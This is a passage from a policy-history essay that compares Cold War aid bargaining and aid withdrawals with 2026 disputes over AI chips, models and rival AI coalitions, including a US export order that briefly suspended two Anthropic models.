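Observers at the time doubted that the broadcasts were the whole reason. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had been assassinated in a coup at the start of the month. According to the CIA's *The Situation in Cambodia*, the killing had almost certainly set off Sihanouk's outburst, because he held the United States responsible for it. Others thought he was angry at Washington's cool response to his plan for a neutral belt across Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, according to *Cambodia Gives Up All American Aid* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. These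 explanations are compatible, and Sihanouk's belief that Washington was behind the coup against its own ally would have given him good reason to want fewer Americans in his capital.

Sihanouk's remarks to an American envoy at the end of November support that reading. The embassy told the Department of State that Sihanouk did not consider the Khmer Serei a real threat, but could not believe that the United States had no influence over the broadcasts. He insisted that ending the aid did not mean ending the friendship, and suggested that a new formula could provide aid later without a large American mission. So he objected partly to the number of foreigners who came with the money. Relations got worse instead, and he broke them off in May 1965 (Country Studies, *Nonaligned Foreign Policy*).

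Indonesia objected to an explicit condition on aid. President Sukarno was waging an undeclared war against the new federation of Malaysia, and Congress had barred further aid unless the president found that it served the American national interest. President Lyndon Johnson declined to make that finding. On 25 March 1964, in front of the American ambassador, Sukarno told anyone who offered aid with political strings to "go to hell with your aid".

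Most of the money had already stopped, so the speech cost Indonesia little. The greater loss had come six months earlier, when the campaign against Malaysia wrecked a stabilisation plan that Western lenders were preparing to support. By 1966 prices were rising by more than 600 per cent a year and the country owed about $2.4 billion abroad, including around $1 billion to the Soviet Union, mostly for weapons. Sukarno had caused much of this by printing money to pay for his projects and his war.

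All three countries later accepted American aid again, but Cambodia and Indonesia did so only after their armies had removed the leaders who refused it. None of the three governments had complained much about the aid projects themselves. Each had come to believe that the aid was part of a policy that threatened it elsewhere, and improving the projects could not have changed that belief.

### An illustration of what a rival offer is worth

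Most governments preferred bargaining to refusing aid. An invented example shows why a second donor made a difference. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a country.

| Choice | Value of the project | Cost of the conditions | What the country is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first donor's offer | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Do without | 0 | 0 | 20, from spending its effort on something else |
| Accept a rival's offer of the same project | 100 | 30 | 70 |

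Suppose a project is worth 100 to a country, the donor's demands take away 60 of that, and refusing would leave the country with 20. With only one donor, the country accepts, because 40 is better than 20. The donor could raise its demands to just under 80 before the country refused. Once a rival offers the same project for 30, the first donor must ask for less than 30 or lose the project. The competition gains the country at least 30, without the country first becoming richer, stronger or better liked.

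Distrust changes this calculation. Suppose the country thinks that the rival has only a 60 per cent chance of finishing, that a half-built project is worth nothing, and that it will have to meet the conditions either way. The rival's offer is then worth 60 minus 30, or 30, so the first donor can keep its original terms, which are worth 40. If the country doubts the first donor equally, that donor's offer falls to 60 minus 60, or nothing, and the country should take the rival's. A country can therefore bargain best when it trusts both donors to finish what they start, and a donor with a reputation for breaking its word has to offer better terms.

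### India's steel plants

India got further with this kind of bargaining than almost any other recipient. Its second five-year plan, which began in 1956, included three state-owned steel plants, each designed to make a million tons a year. In 1953 the government agreed with two West German firms, Krupp and Demag, on a plant at Rourkela. In February 1955 it signed with the Soviet Union for a plant at Bhilai, on credit repayable in rupees. A consortium of British companies then won the contract for the third, at Durgapur, with loans from the British government and British banks.

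Western governments and the World Bank had shown little enthusiasm for state-owned steel in a poor country. It is hard to prove that the Soviet offer changed their minds, because the West German talks came first and British manufacturers wanted the orders anyway. But Indian negotiators could quote the low Soviet interest rate to everyone else. In 1958, when India could not find foreign currency fast enough to meet the payments for Rourkela, West Germany lent it the money. Because the work was split among three countries, no single foreign government could hold up the whole steel programme.

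India bargained less successfully over Bokaro, a larger plant for which it turned to the United States. The American government paid for a study by the United States Steel Corporation, which estimated that the first stage would cost close to $900 million and recommended that Americans manage the plant for years. President John F. Kennedy wanted to support the plant, but a committee he had appointed under General Lucius Clay advised against aid for state-owned industries that competed with private ones. In August 1963 the House of Representatives voted to restrict aid for projects of that size. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, withdrew the request to spare Kennedy a defeat.

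The Soviet Union agreed to build the Bokaro steel plant in January 1965, with a credit of a little over $200 million. By then India had no other willing donor, which weakened its position. An Indian engineering company, M. N. Dastur, had already prepared a design and expected to lead the work. Soviet engineers took over the design and accepted few of the savings that Dastur proposed. The first blast furnace did not start until 1972. India's earlier threat to go to Moscow had failed to move the US Congress, because a rival offer helps only if the donor cares who gets the project. Many members objected to public ownership more than they feared Soviet influence in India.

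### Afghanistan's roads

Afghanistan had less to bargain with than India. It was poor and landlocked, and it shared a long border with the Soviet Union, so its main asset was that neither superpower wanted the other to dominate it. Mohammed Daoud, prime minister from 1953 to 1963, is supposed to have said that he was happiest when he could light an American cigarette with Soviet matches.

An American company had been building dams and canals in Afghanistan's Helmand Valley since 1946, at first with Afghan money and from 1949 with American loans. But an American government bank declined to fund paving Kabul's streets, which it did not consider a productive investment. Soviet crews paved them in the mid-1950s, and visitors and officials could all see the result. Bulganin and Khrushchev offered Afghanistan a $100 million credit on their 1955 tour.

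American spending rose in response. Over the next decade the Americans built the road from Kabul to Kandahar and improved the one from Kabul to Pakistan. Soviet engineers dug a tunnel through the Hindu Kush for the road north, and built the road from the Soviet border through Herat to Kandahar, where it met the American one. The Soviet Union built Kabul's airport and the United States built Kandahar's. Together the two donors gave Afghanistan much of a national road network, though neither had planned one.

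Daoud's government was less successful in getting weapons from both sides. Washington turned down its requests, mainly out of regard for Pakistan, an American ally. The Soviet Union began to supply the Afghan army in 1956 and trained many of its officers. From then on, Afghanistan could balance donors against each other for roads and schools but not for arms, where relying on one supplier was more dangerous.

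### When bargaining failed

Afghanistan also shows how competition between donors could cause waste. By the time Kandahar's airport was ready in the early 1960s, longer-range jets no longer needed to refuel there. In Kabul, a Soviet-backed polytechnic and an American-backed engineering faculty taught in different languages and to different standards. A government that accepted every offer had to staff and maintain every project, and competing donors had little reason to point out when a project duplicated something the country already had.

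Recipients also built up debt. In the late 1960s Afghanistan began to pay the Soviet Union in natural gas, sold below world market prices through a pipeline that had no other customer. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah obtained a large dam with American and British money and industrial projects from the Soviet bloc. He also bought a lot of equipment from Western suppliers on expensive short-term credit. By 1966 Ghana owed several hundred million dollars, and the price of cocoa, the export that was supposed to repay the debt, had collapsed.

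A coup could then suddenly end the balance between donors. Soldiers overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966, sent the Soviet and Chinese technicians home and left some of their projects unfinished. In Afghanistan, Soviet-trained officers helped Daoud seize power in 1973 and killed him in another coup in 1978. The Soviet army invaded in 1979 along the road that Soviet engineers had built.

Donors also became less willing to give aid. In 1968 Congress approved the smallest foreign-aid budget in about twenty years, and American spending in Afghanistan had already fallen. As relations between the superpowers improved, they worried less about recipients' threats to turn to the other side. Recipients had no control over this, and a country that had counted on donors competing indefinitely could be left with only one, as India had been at Bokaro.

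### Washington asks its AI partners to choose

Washington has put a condition on membership of Pax Silica that resembles those of 1951. Chan and Tang reported that in October 2026 the State Department said countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". The department did not name the World AI Cooperation Organization, but plainly meant it.

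In August, Reuters saw a draft letter making the same demand. The State Department had addressed it to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June, some of which had not yet joined Pax Silica. The draft, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and said that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The department had not sent the letter by 9 November.

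"Substantively engaging" is as vague as the 1951 promise to remove causes of international tension. Sending a minister to Shanghai, chairing a committee, or adopting a Chinese technical standard might all count. The vagueness lets Washington overlook what a useful partner does, but it also makes it hard for governments to estimate what they would give up by joining, which was a large part of what neutral governments disliked in 1951.

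China does not appear to have set a matching rule for its organization, though it could. Beijing also has other ways to attach conditions to its help. Chinese state lenders have usually expected borrowers to hire Chinese contractors, and the August report also said that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia deal with both

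Kazakhstan, the only country known to belong to both groups, depends on American suppliers for most of the expensive parts of its AI plans. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on open weights from the American company Meta. Its planned "data center valley", in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, is to hold 100,000 advanced Nvidia processors.

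China's share is smaller but not trivial. Kazakhstan developed another national model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and total Chinese investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Allen Alekeyev, a commentator for the Astana Times, thinks the government gives each power a different role, offering a platform for American rules on AI safety to Washington and Kazakhstan's presence in a Chinese-led institution to Beijing (Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*). He also concedes that the draft letter shows how little room the government has left to maneuver.

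This resembles Daoud's policy, and the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova describes Kazakhstan's position as "very precarious". Unlike Afghanistan, Kazakhstan has minerals and electricity to bargain with, so expelling it from Pax Silica would do the United States some harm too. But Kazakhstan probably could not replace the American chips, so it would be hurt sooner than the United States would.

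Indonesia joined the Chinese-led organization to get training, infrastructure and a larger part in setting the rules, according to *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026). Its trade agreement with the United States obliges it to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could threaten American interests. Analysts told Yuniar that joining the organization might test that agreement and limit Indonesia's access to American models. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who represented Indonesia at the Shanghai conference, saw room for both countries' initiatives (Antara News, *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives*, 2026). Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to the government, said that Indonesia should be able to belong to both "and choose the best system".

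In November Indonesia was among the five countries that came under the new American chip licences. The stated reason was the risk of diversion, and nothing public shows a connection to Indonesia's membership in the Chinese organization. Malaysia and Brazil, two of the other four countries, are also founding members, but Singapore, which is on the list too, was only considering membership in October. Officials in Jakarta may still suspect that the licences were a punishment for joining, which is a problem for any donor that controls licences and also wants political loyalty.

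Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain does business with both American and Chinese companies. At the end of August, it launched a ready-made computing package for Saudi businesses with the American chipmaker AMD (Arab News, *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026). Within days it had also announced humain-m3, an Arabic-language model based on an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic material (Liu, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, 2026).

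The article, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who says the Saudis have gained infrastructure they can control and upgrade. That is probably true of the model's weights. But MiniMax delivered the model on commission from Humain, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). If MiniMax did most of the work, Humain may own a model it cannot yet improve alone, and would depend on a Chinese company for know-how and American companies for chips. Nehru's officials would have found this arrangement familiar, and might have preferred it to depending on one country for both.

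### Is the room to bargain shrinking?

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics thinks staying non-aligned is harder now than in the Cold War, because much denser networks of trade, technology and finance connect countries to both powers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) also thinks capable middle powers can use their position to their advantage, and describes how three of them do it.

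South Korea has put off choosing between the United States and China because siding with either would do it serious harm. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave Seoul more time, though in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.

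Singapore chooses partners task by task and promotes itself as a reliable regulator. Tran reasons that nobody can fully inspect how an advanced AI model reaches its answers, so customers have to rely on audits and certificates, which a country trusted by both sides can supply. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit of major economies, it pushed the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

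The Korean case is the most convincing of the three, because the waivers were concrete and worth a lot of money. Tran offers less evidence that either superpower has made concessions in return for Singapore's certificates or India's choice of language. All three countries also have strong technology sectors or unusual diplomatic weight. Tran acknowledges leaving out Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and countries with fewer engineers than those would find the strategies even harder to copy. The contrast with the Cold War may also be overstated, since India and Afghanistan moved fairly freely between the blocs.

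The evidence from 2026 suggests that recipients' room to bargain varies across parts of AI. It is shrinking for the newest chips, because China cannot yet offer an equal substitute. A government that wants American processors in large numbers must accept American licences and, increasingly, American views on whom else it deals with. Recipients will also have less room to bargain over formal memberships if Washington enforces its condition.

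Recipients have more room to refuse or bargain over AI models than before. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, rose from under 15 per cent to over 54 per cent in a year, CNN reported in September. That figure reflects the choices of price-conscious developers and leaves out most of the business that large companies do directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it shows that there is a real alternative. A foreign ministry also cannot easily attach a political condition to a model that anyone can download. In the earlier illustration, a free model might raise the value of doing without a donor from 20 to 50. An offer with conditions that reduce its value by 60 would then fail even if no rival government had made one.

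Companies and allied governments are hedging too, which makes an exclusive rule harder to enforce. Japan is closely aligned with Washington but will not rule out cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses, according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto quoted by Chan and Tang.

Washington has tried to make neutral countries choose sides before. In the 1950s, Dulles's attacks on neutrality did not stop India, Afghanistan and Egypt from taking Soviet credits. By the end of the decade, the United States had created a new development loan fund, partly in response to Soviet aid, and had greatly increased its aid to India without asking it to join an alliance. American officials had concluded that a neutral India was better than one that depended on Moscow. They could reach the same conclusion about Kazakhstan, particularly if they need its minerals. But they have more reason to keep insisting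 on a choice this time, because a country that turns away from the United States has to accept worse chips as long as American ones are the best.

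## Sudden withdrawal of aid and the turn to self-reliance

A government that had bargained well could still lose what it had won if the donor changed its mind. Withdrawing aid often did more damage than attaching harsh conditions to it, because the recipient had usually made plans or built something based on the promise. The United States was the donor in three of the four cases below and the Soviet Union in one, but that count partly reflects which archives are open and does not show which donor kept its word more often. Recipients usually responded by talking about self-reliance, and some achieved a good deal of it, though rarely without foreign help.

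### The Aswan High Dam, 1956

Egypt wanted a dam at Aswan, in the south of the country, to hold back the Nile's yearly flood, water new farmland and generate electricity. It would cost about $1.3 billion, of which Egypt needed some $400 million in foreign currency. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered nearly $70 million to begin the work, according to History.com's *United States withdraws offer of aid for Aswan Dam* (2009). The World Bank was prepared to lend about $200 million more.

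The donors wanted a political return for their money. In September 1955 Egypt had agreed to buy arms from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union. According to a British embassy paper printed with the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, July 11, 1956* (1956), a main reason for the offer was the hope of limiting Egypt to that one purchase and keeping other communist technicians out of the country.

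The offer required Egypt to set aside its own money for the dam, limit its other foreign borrowing and agree with Sudan on how to share the Nile. In an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive, Parker Hart, the deputy head of the American embassy in Cairo, recalled that President Gamal Abdel Nasser struck out the clauses on Sudan and on Egypt's spending priorities, calling them "a denigration of Egypt". Nasser also had reason to be wary of such terms, because foreign control of Egypt's finances in the 1870s had led to the British occupation of 1882.

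Over the next few months the offer lost support in Washington. Egypt kept trading cotton for Soviet-bloc arms, and in May 1956 it recognised communist China. American cotton growers feared competition from land the dam would irrigate, supporters of Israel did not want to strengthen Nasser, and Congress threatened to forbid any spending on the dam.

On 13 July Dulles, the Secretary of State, told President Eisenhower that the Egyptians were now willing to accept the original terms, but that American views on the merits had "somewhat altered" (the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces his record of the conversation). The United States withdrew its offer just as Egypt stopped resisting the conditions, which must have made the conditions look like a pretext.

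Officials had warned Dulles to be careful about how he withdrew the offer. The British paper said that withdrawal risked "a serious propaganda defeat" in the Middle East and would let Moscow present itself as a donor that attached no political conditions. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, Allen, the assistant secretary for the region, advised refusing privately and holding out hope of later help if Egypt showed that it wanted to cooperate. The memorandum is marked "Not approved" at the end. On 19 July Dulles turned down the Egyptian ambassador, Ahmed Hussein, and announced the decision to the press. Britain withdrew its offer the next day, and the World Bank's loan, which depended on the two grants, lapsed. Fraser Wilkins, who directed Near Eastern affairs at the State Department, later told an interviewer that Dulles had withdrawn the offer only "for the time being".

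On 26 July Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which was mainly British- and French-owned, and said its revenue would pay for the dam. The cut-off was at least the occasion for this, though perhaps not the whole cause. Hussein told Hart that Nasser had warned him, before he left for Washington, not to be surprised if Egypt took the canal. James Cortada, an economic officer in Cairo, thought Nasser had set a trap and Dulles had walked into it. Both men were speaking long after the event, and Cortada plainly disliked Nasser. But Egypt had other reasons to want the canal, which the company was due to hand over in 1968 anyway.

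Moscow was slow to take over the dam. Days after the American refusal, the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, said his government was not inclined to help with it, according to JTA's *Nasser May Seek to Cover His Aswan Dam Failure by Attacking Israel*. But on 24 July the Soviet ambassador in Cairo said Moscow would finance the dam if Egypt asked, according to Byroade's (1956) *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. Moscow extended its first credit for the dam only at the end of 1958. Work began in January 1960 and took ten years.

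Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in the autumn of 1956, and the canal stayed shut until the following spring. But Egypt kept the canal and got its dam, although it needed Soviet engineers to build the dam. John McDonald, another American economic officer, remembered that Soviet drills broke on the Aswan granite and that the builders had to buy American drills and trucks instead.

The Water Diplomat's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026) summarises a study of the affair by Asit Biswas and Cecilia Tortajada. They call Egypt's aim "infrastructural sovereignty", meaning public works that would make a new state less dependent on others. Egypt did fairly well by that measure, because it exchanged Western conditions for Soviet credit and gained a source of income that no donor could withdraw.

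### The Soviet specialists leave China, 1960

China's distrust had different roots from Egypt's, because China was a communist ally of the Soviet Union and had never been its colony. It had also received far more help than Egypt. Under agreements from the 1950s, the Soviet Union supplied around 150 large industrial projects and sent thousands of engineers, scientists and military advisers. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb, but broke that promise in June 1959.

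By then the two governments were quarrelling over Khrushchev's attack on Stalin's memory, his efforts to improve relations with Washington, and proposals for joint military facilities that Mao Zedong saw as a bid to control China. In July 1960 Moscow announced that it would recall all its specialists. They left within about six weeks, and the Soviet Union cancelled hundreds of contracts and joint projects.

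Two days after informing Beijing, Khrushchev explained the decision to the East German party in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee* (1960). He wrote that about 1,500 specialists were still in China, and that Chinese officials had been dismissing their technical advice as outdated and giving them political material in Russian to turn them against their own government. The specialists could not bear this "environment of distrust and suspicion", he wrote, and many had asked to go home. He added that Moscow had offered to withdraw them in 1956 and again in 1958, but China had asked for them to stay.

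Khrushchev's letter is hardly neutral, since he was writing to a party whose support he wanted. The earlier offers do show that the two sides had already discussed ending the programme. But in 1960 Moscow withdrew aid over political disagreements without asking what China wanted, four years after Khrushchev had told poor countries that socialist help came without political commitments. Beijing later publicised the details, so other recipients heard about them.

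China's leaders revived a wartime slogan that means roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". They had some success. China repaid its Soviet debts early and tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. The bomb's code name, 596, referred to June 1959, when Moscow refused to supply the sample. But Chinese scientists had relied partly on Soviet training, designs and equipment, and from 1963 China bought complete factories from Japan and Western Europe, so its self-reliance largely meant no longer depending on one supplier.

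The harm done by the recall is hard to separate from that of other disasters. The recall left factories half-finished, but it came in the middle of the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people. Chinese officials partly blamed Moscow for the famine, although it had begun before the specialists left and its main cause was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside quickly. The Great Leap had been a move away from Soviet methods, so China had started to turn towards self-reliance two years before the cut-off. From 1964 the government also spent a large share of its investment on moving industry to remote inland provinces, where many plants ran at a loss. It did this mainly because it feared an attack by the United States or, later, the Soviet Union.

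China later did the same to its own clients. In July 1978 it ended aid to Vietnam and Albania within days of each other, because of political quarrels, and recalled its specialists from both countries.

### Food aid to India by the month, 1965–67

A 1954 American law let poor countries buy surplus grain with their own currencies instead of dollars. India became the largest customer, and in 1960 the two governments agreed on about 17 million tons over four years. Indian planners came to rely on the shipments because they wanted to spend scarce foreign currency on steel and machinery.

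When the last grain agreement with India ran out in the summer of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson declined to sign another long one. He released grain for a month or two at a time, often deciding at the last moment. Johnson called this a "short tether", and others said that India was living "from ship to mouth". The policy was more a series of threatened cut-offs than a single real one. The timing was very bad for India, because the monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and India's grain harvest fell from about 89 million tons to 72 million.

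Johnson had several reasons. He thought India had neglected farming and would keep doing so as long as American wheat was guaranteed, and he wanted other rich countries to share the cost. He had also suspended aid to India and Pakistan when they went to war in September 1965, and he resented Indian criticism of the war in Vietnam. In November 1965 India's agriculture minister, C. Subramaniam, secretly agreed with his American counterpart in Rome to spend more on farming, fertiliser and new kinds of seed. Grain shipments then sped up, and during 1966 the United States sent more than 8 million tons, around a fifth of its wheat crop.

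Aid to India remained uncertain. India's new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, devalued the rupee in June 1966 under pressure from Washington and the World Bank, and received less aid in return than she had expected. In July she signed a statement in Moscow that condemned the bombing of North Vietnam. Johnson then delayed a new grain agreement for months while part of the state of Bihar came close to famine, but India did not change its view of the war.

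India did change its farming. In 1966 it bought 18,000 tons of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico, and the government promised farmers good prices and cheap fertiliser. The wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1964–65 to nearly 24 million in 1970–71. At the end of 1971 India stopped taking American food on easy terms.

Johnson claimed in his memoirs that the tether had worked, and it may have strengthened Subramaniam against colleagues who preferred to spend on industry. But Subramaniam had started to plan the change in 1964, before the tether, and good rain in 1967 also helped. The seed came out of research in Mexico funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, so a programme that India pursued partly to escape American pressure relied on American know-how.

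Most of the early gains from India's push for self-reliance in wheat went to irrigated districts such as Punjab and to farmers who could afford the inputs. The new seeds also needed fertiliser and fuel that India had to import. When oil prices jumped and the rains failed again in the early 1970s, India borrowed wheat from the Soviet Union. By 1975 it had resumed accepting American food aid, though it never again depended on one president's monthly decision.

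### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors, 1978–82

The United States withdrew its help from the nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, because of a new law. In 1963 it had agreed to supply two reactors and, for thirty years, the enriched uranium to run them. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there and to allow inspections. An American loan paid most of the foreign cost, and the station began producing electricity in 1969.

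India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a two-year grace period, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state could receive American fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, even under agreements the United States had already signed. India refused. It argued that it had kept its promises at Tarapur and that one party could not add new conditions to a contract fifteen years later.

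President Jimmy Carter tried to keep fuel shipments to India going. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed exports, voted unanimously against two shipments, and Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by two votes. This showed India how little its supply depended on its own conduct. Neither government wanted a complete break, partly because India hinted that it would consider itself free of the inspections if American deliveries stopped. In 1982 Ronald Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel and that the inspections would stay.

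The reactors kept running, and Indian engineers learned to avoid designs that needed enriched fuel. The cut-off strengthened a preference that went back to Homi Bhabha, the programme's founder, in the 1950s. India built a series of heavy-water reactors that burn natural uranium, of which it has some. Canada had helped with the first of these but also stopped cooperating after the 1974 test, and the first one India built mostly by itself began working near Madras in 1983. Self-reliance left India with small reactors that were often late, and in the early 2000s nuclear power still supplied only about 3 per cent of its electricity. By then India was short of uranium, and in 2008 it accepted inspections at its civilian plants in return for access to foreign fuel.

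### An illustration of how much risk is worth taking

These governments had to decide whether a better foreign system was worth the risk of losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign system is worth 100 a year to a country and one it controls is worth 80. A cut-off would do 150 of damage, counting the lost service and the trouble of replacing it. On average, the foreign system is worth 100 minus 150 times the yearly chance of a cut-off. It beats the country's own system as long as that chance is below 20/150, or about 13 per cent.

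| Situation | Foreign system | Home system | Cost of a cut-off | Highest yearly chance worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 150 | 13% |
| The country keeps a reserve or a backup | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40% |
| The home system is much weaker | 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| The home system is nearly as good | 100 | 95 | 150 | 3% |

A 13 per cent chance of a cut-off each year means a roughly even chance of at least one in five years. A country can therefore be quite distrustful and still be right to buy the foreign system. It can often do more by limiting the damage from a cut-off than by building a replacement. India's grain reserves did this for food, and a second supplier can do it for fuel.

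The calculation leaves out that a government usually has to guess the chance of a cut-off, and that it learns from what happens to others. Egypt's experience in 1956 would have raised the estimate of any government waiting for an American loan. The calculation also treats a cut-off as bad luck, but the donor chooses it and is more likely to do so when the recipient has most to lose.

### Washington suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

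On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos, with added safeguards to stop people from using its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Three days later, in a letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not readily separate Americans from everyone else on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Its older models stayed available. By several accounts, this was the first American export control on particular AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

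The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. By the company's account, this consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor, already known, and detectable by other public models.

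Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It had a commercial interest in making this argument, and outsiders had to rely mostly on its account of how serious the flaw was.

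Some observers suspected the order had another motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for security. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The motive made little difference to a hospital or ministry abroad, which had lost a service because of a dispute in which it had no say, as Egypt had lost American funding for its dam partly because of cotton growers in the American South.

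The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its newest model to vetted partners at the government's request.

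This cut-off did the least damage of those described here. It lasted eighteen days, hardly anyone can have come to depend on a model that was three days old, and customers could fall back on an older one. In the terms of the illustration, it raised the estimated chance of a cut-off, because until June a buyer could reasonably have assumed that Washington controlled only the hardware.

### What other governments said and did

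The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to 200 institutions in 15 countries to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported the responses. French president Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, but agreed that the dangers of AI were real. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that other countries would be doing wrong if they did not "build out and diversify". French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau compared AI with nuclear power and said that a country dependent on others "can be unplugged overnight".

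These statements resemble the reactions in Cairo and New Delhi decades earlier, though they came from leaders of rich countries with American defence guarantees. The actions that followed were more modest. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details. Some European agencies had begun to move away from American data companies before June. As of late October, many governments had yet to make serious moves of any kind, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

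They may have been right to wait. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best policy depends on the "frontier premium", the gap between the strongest models and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can use an open-weight model and worry little about Washington. If it is large, the foreign system is worth much more, which in the illustration justifies a larger risk. But a large gap also gives the United States more reason to restrict access, because the models would then have military uses that nobody else could match. A national model would help little in that case, because it would be far behind. Carnegie's researchers recommend leverage of the kind that Chavez saw in Pax Silica membership, such as a place in the chip supply chain. India used similar leverage in 1980 when it hinted that it might end the inspections at Tarapur.

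### India, the United Arab Emirates and sovereign AI

Some countries had begun to prepare long before June through sovereign AI programmes, in which governments try to gain more control over the data, models, computers and skills that their AI depends on. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) takes India and the United Arab Emirates as leading examples, and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that varies across the parts of an AI system.

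India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of just over a billion dollars. The mission rents processors to Indian researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, and in 2025 it chose an Indian company, Sarvam, to build a national language model using these processors. The United Arab Emirates has put state money into open models in Arabic and English, a university devoted to AI, and G42, a technology group that builds data centres at home and abroad.

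The two programmes met in February 2026, when G42 agreed to install one of India's most powerful AI supercomputers. Emirati money will pay for it, and the American company Cerebras will supply the hardware. The data will stay in India under Indian rules. Joshi sees the deal as a middle way between full independence and dependence on one power. India had also sought a middle way when it split its steel plants among three countries.

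The plan would stop foreign companies from removing the data or closing the accounts of Indian users, but Washington could still refuse spare parts or the next generation of chips. An Indian agency might also find specialised American hardware difficult to maintain alone. The Emirates have accepted a similar limit. To get American chips and investment, G42 agreed to give up Chinese equipment, so its independence from others depends on Washington's permission. Other countries' projects also rely on American hardware. Joshi cites a survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that Nvidia supplied the graphics processors for 52 per cent of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects it tracked.

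Full self-reliance would mean making advanced chips, and even China, with a far larger industry and a decade of strong reasons to try, has not caught up with the best American ones. Most governments could more realistically aim for what India achieved with food, producing the ordinary supply at home and being able to survive an interruption of the rest. A national model that handles public services in local languages could meet that aim without matching Fable. It would still cost money that a poor country could spend on teachers or clinics, and that spending is harder to justify if free Chinese models already do the job.

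### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The suspension in June took away a service, and in November the Commerce Department restricted supplies that had not yet arrived. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires an American licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule introduced the licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries.

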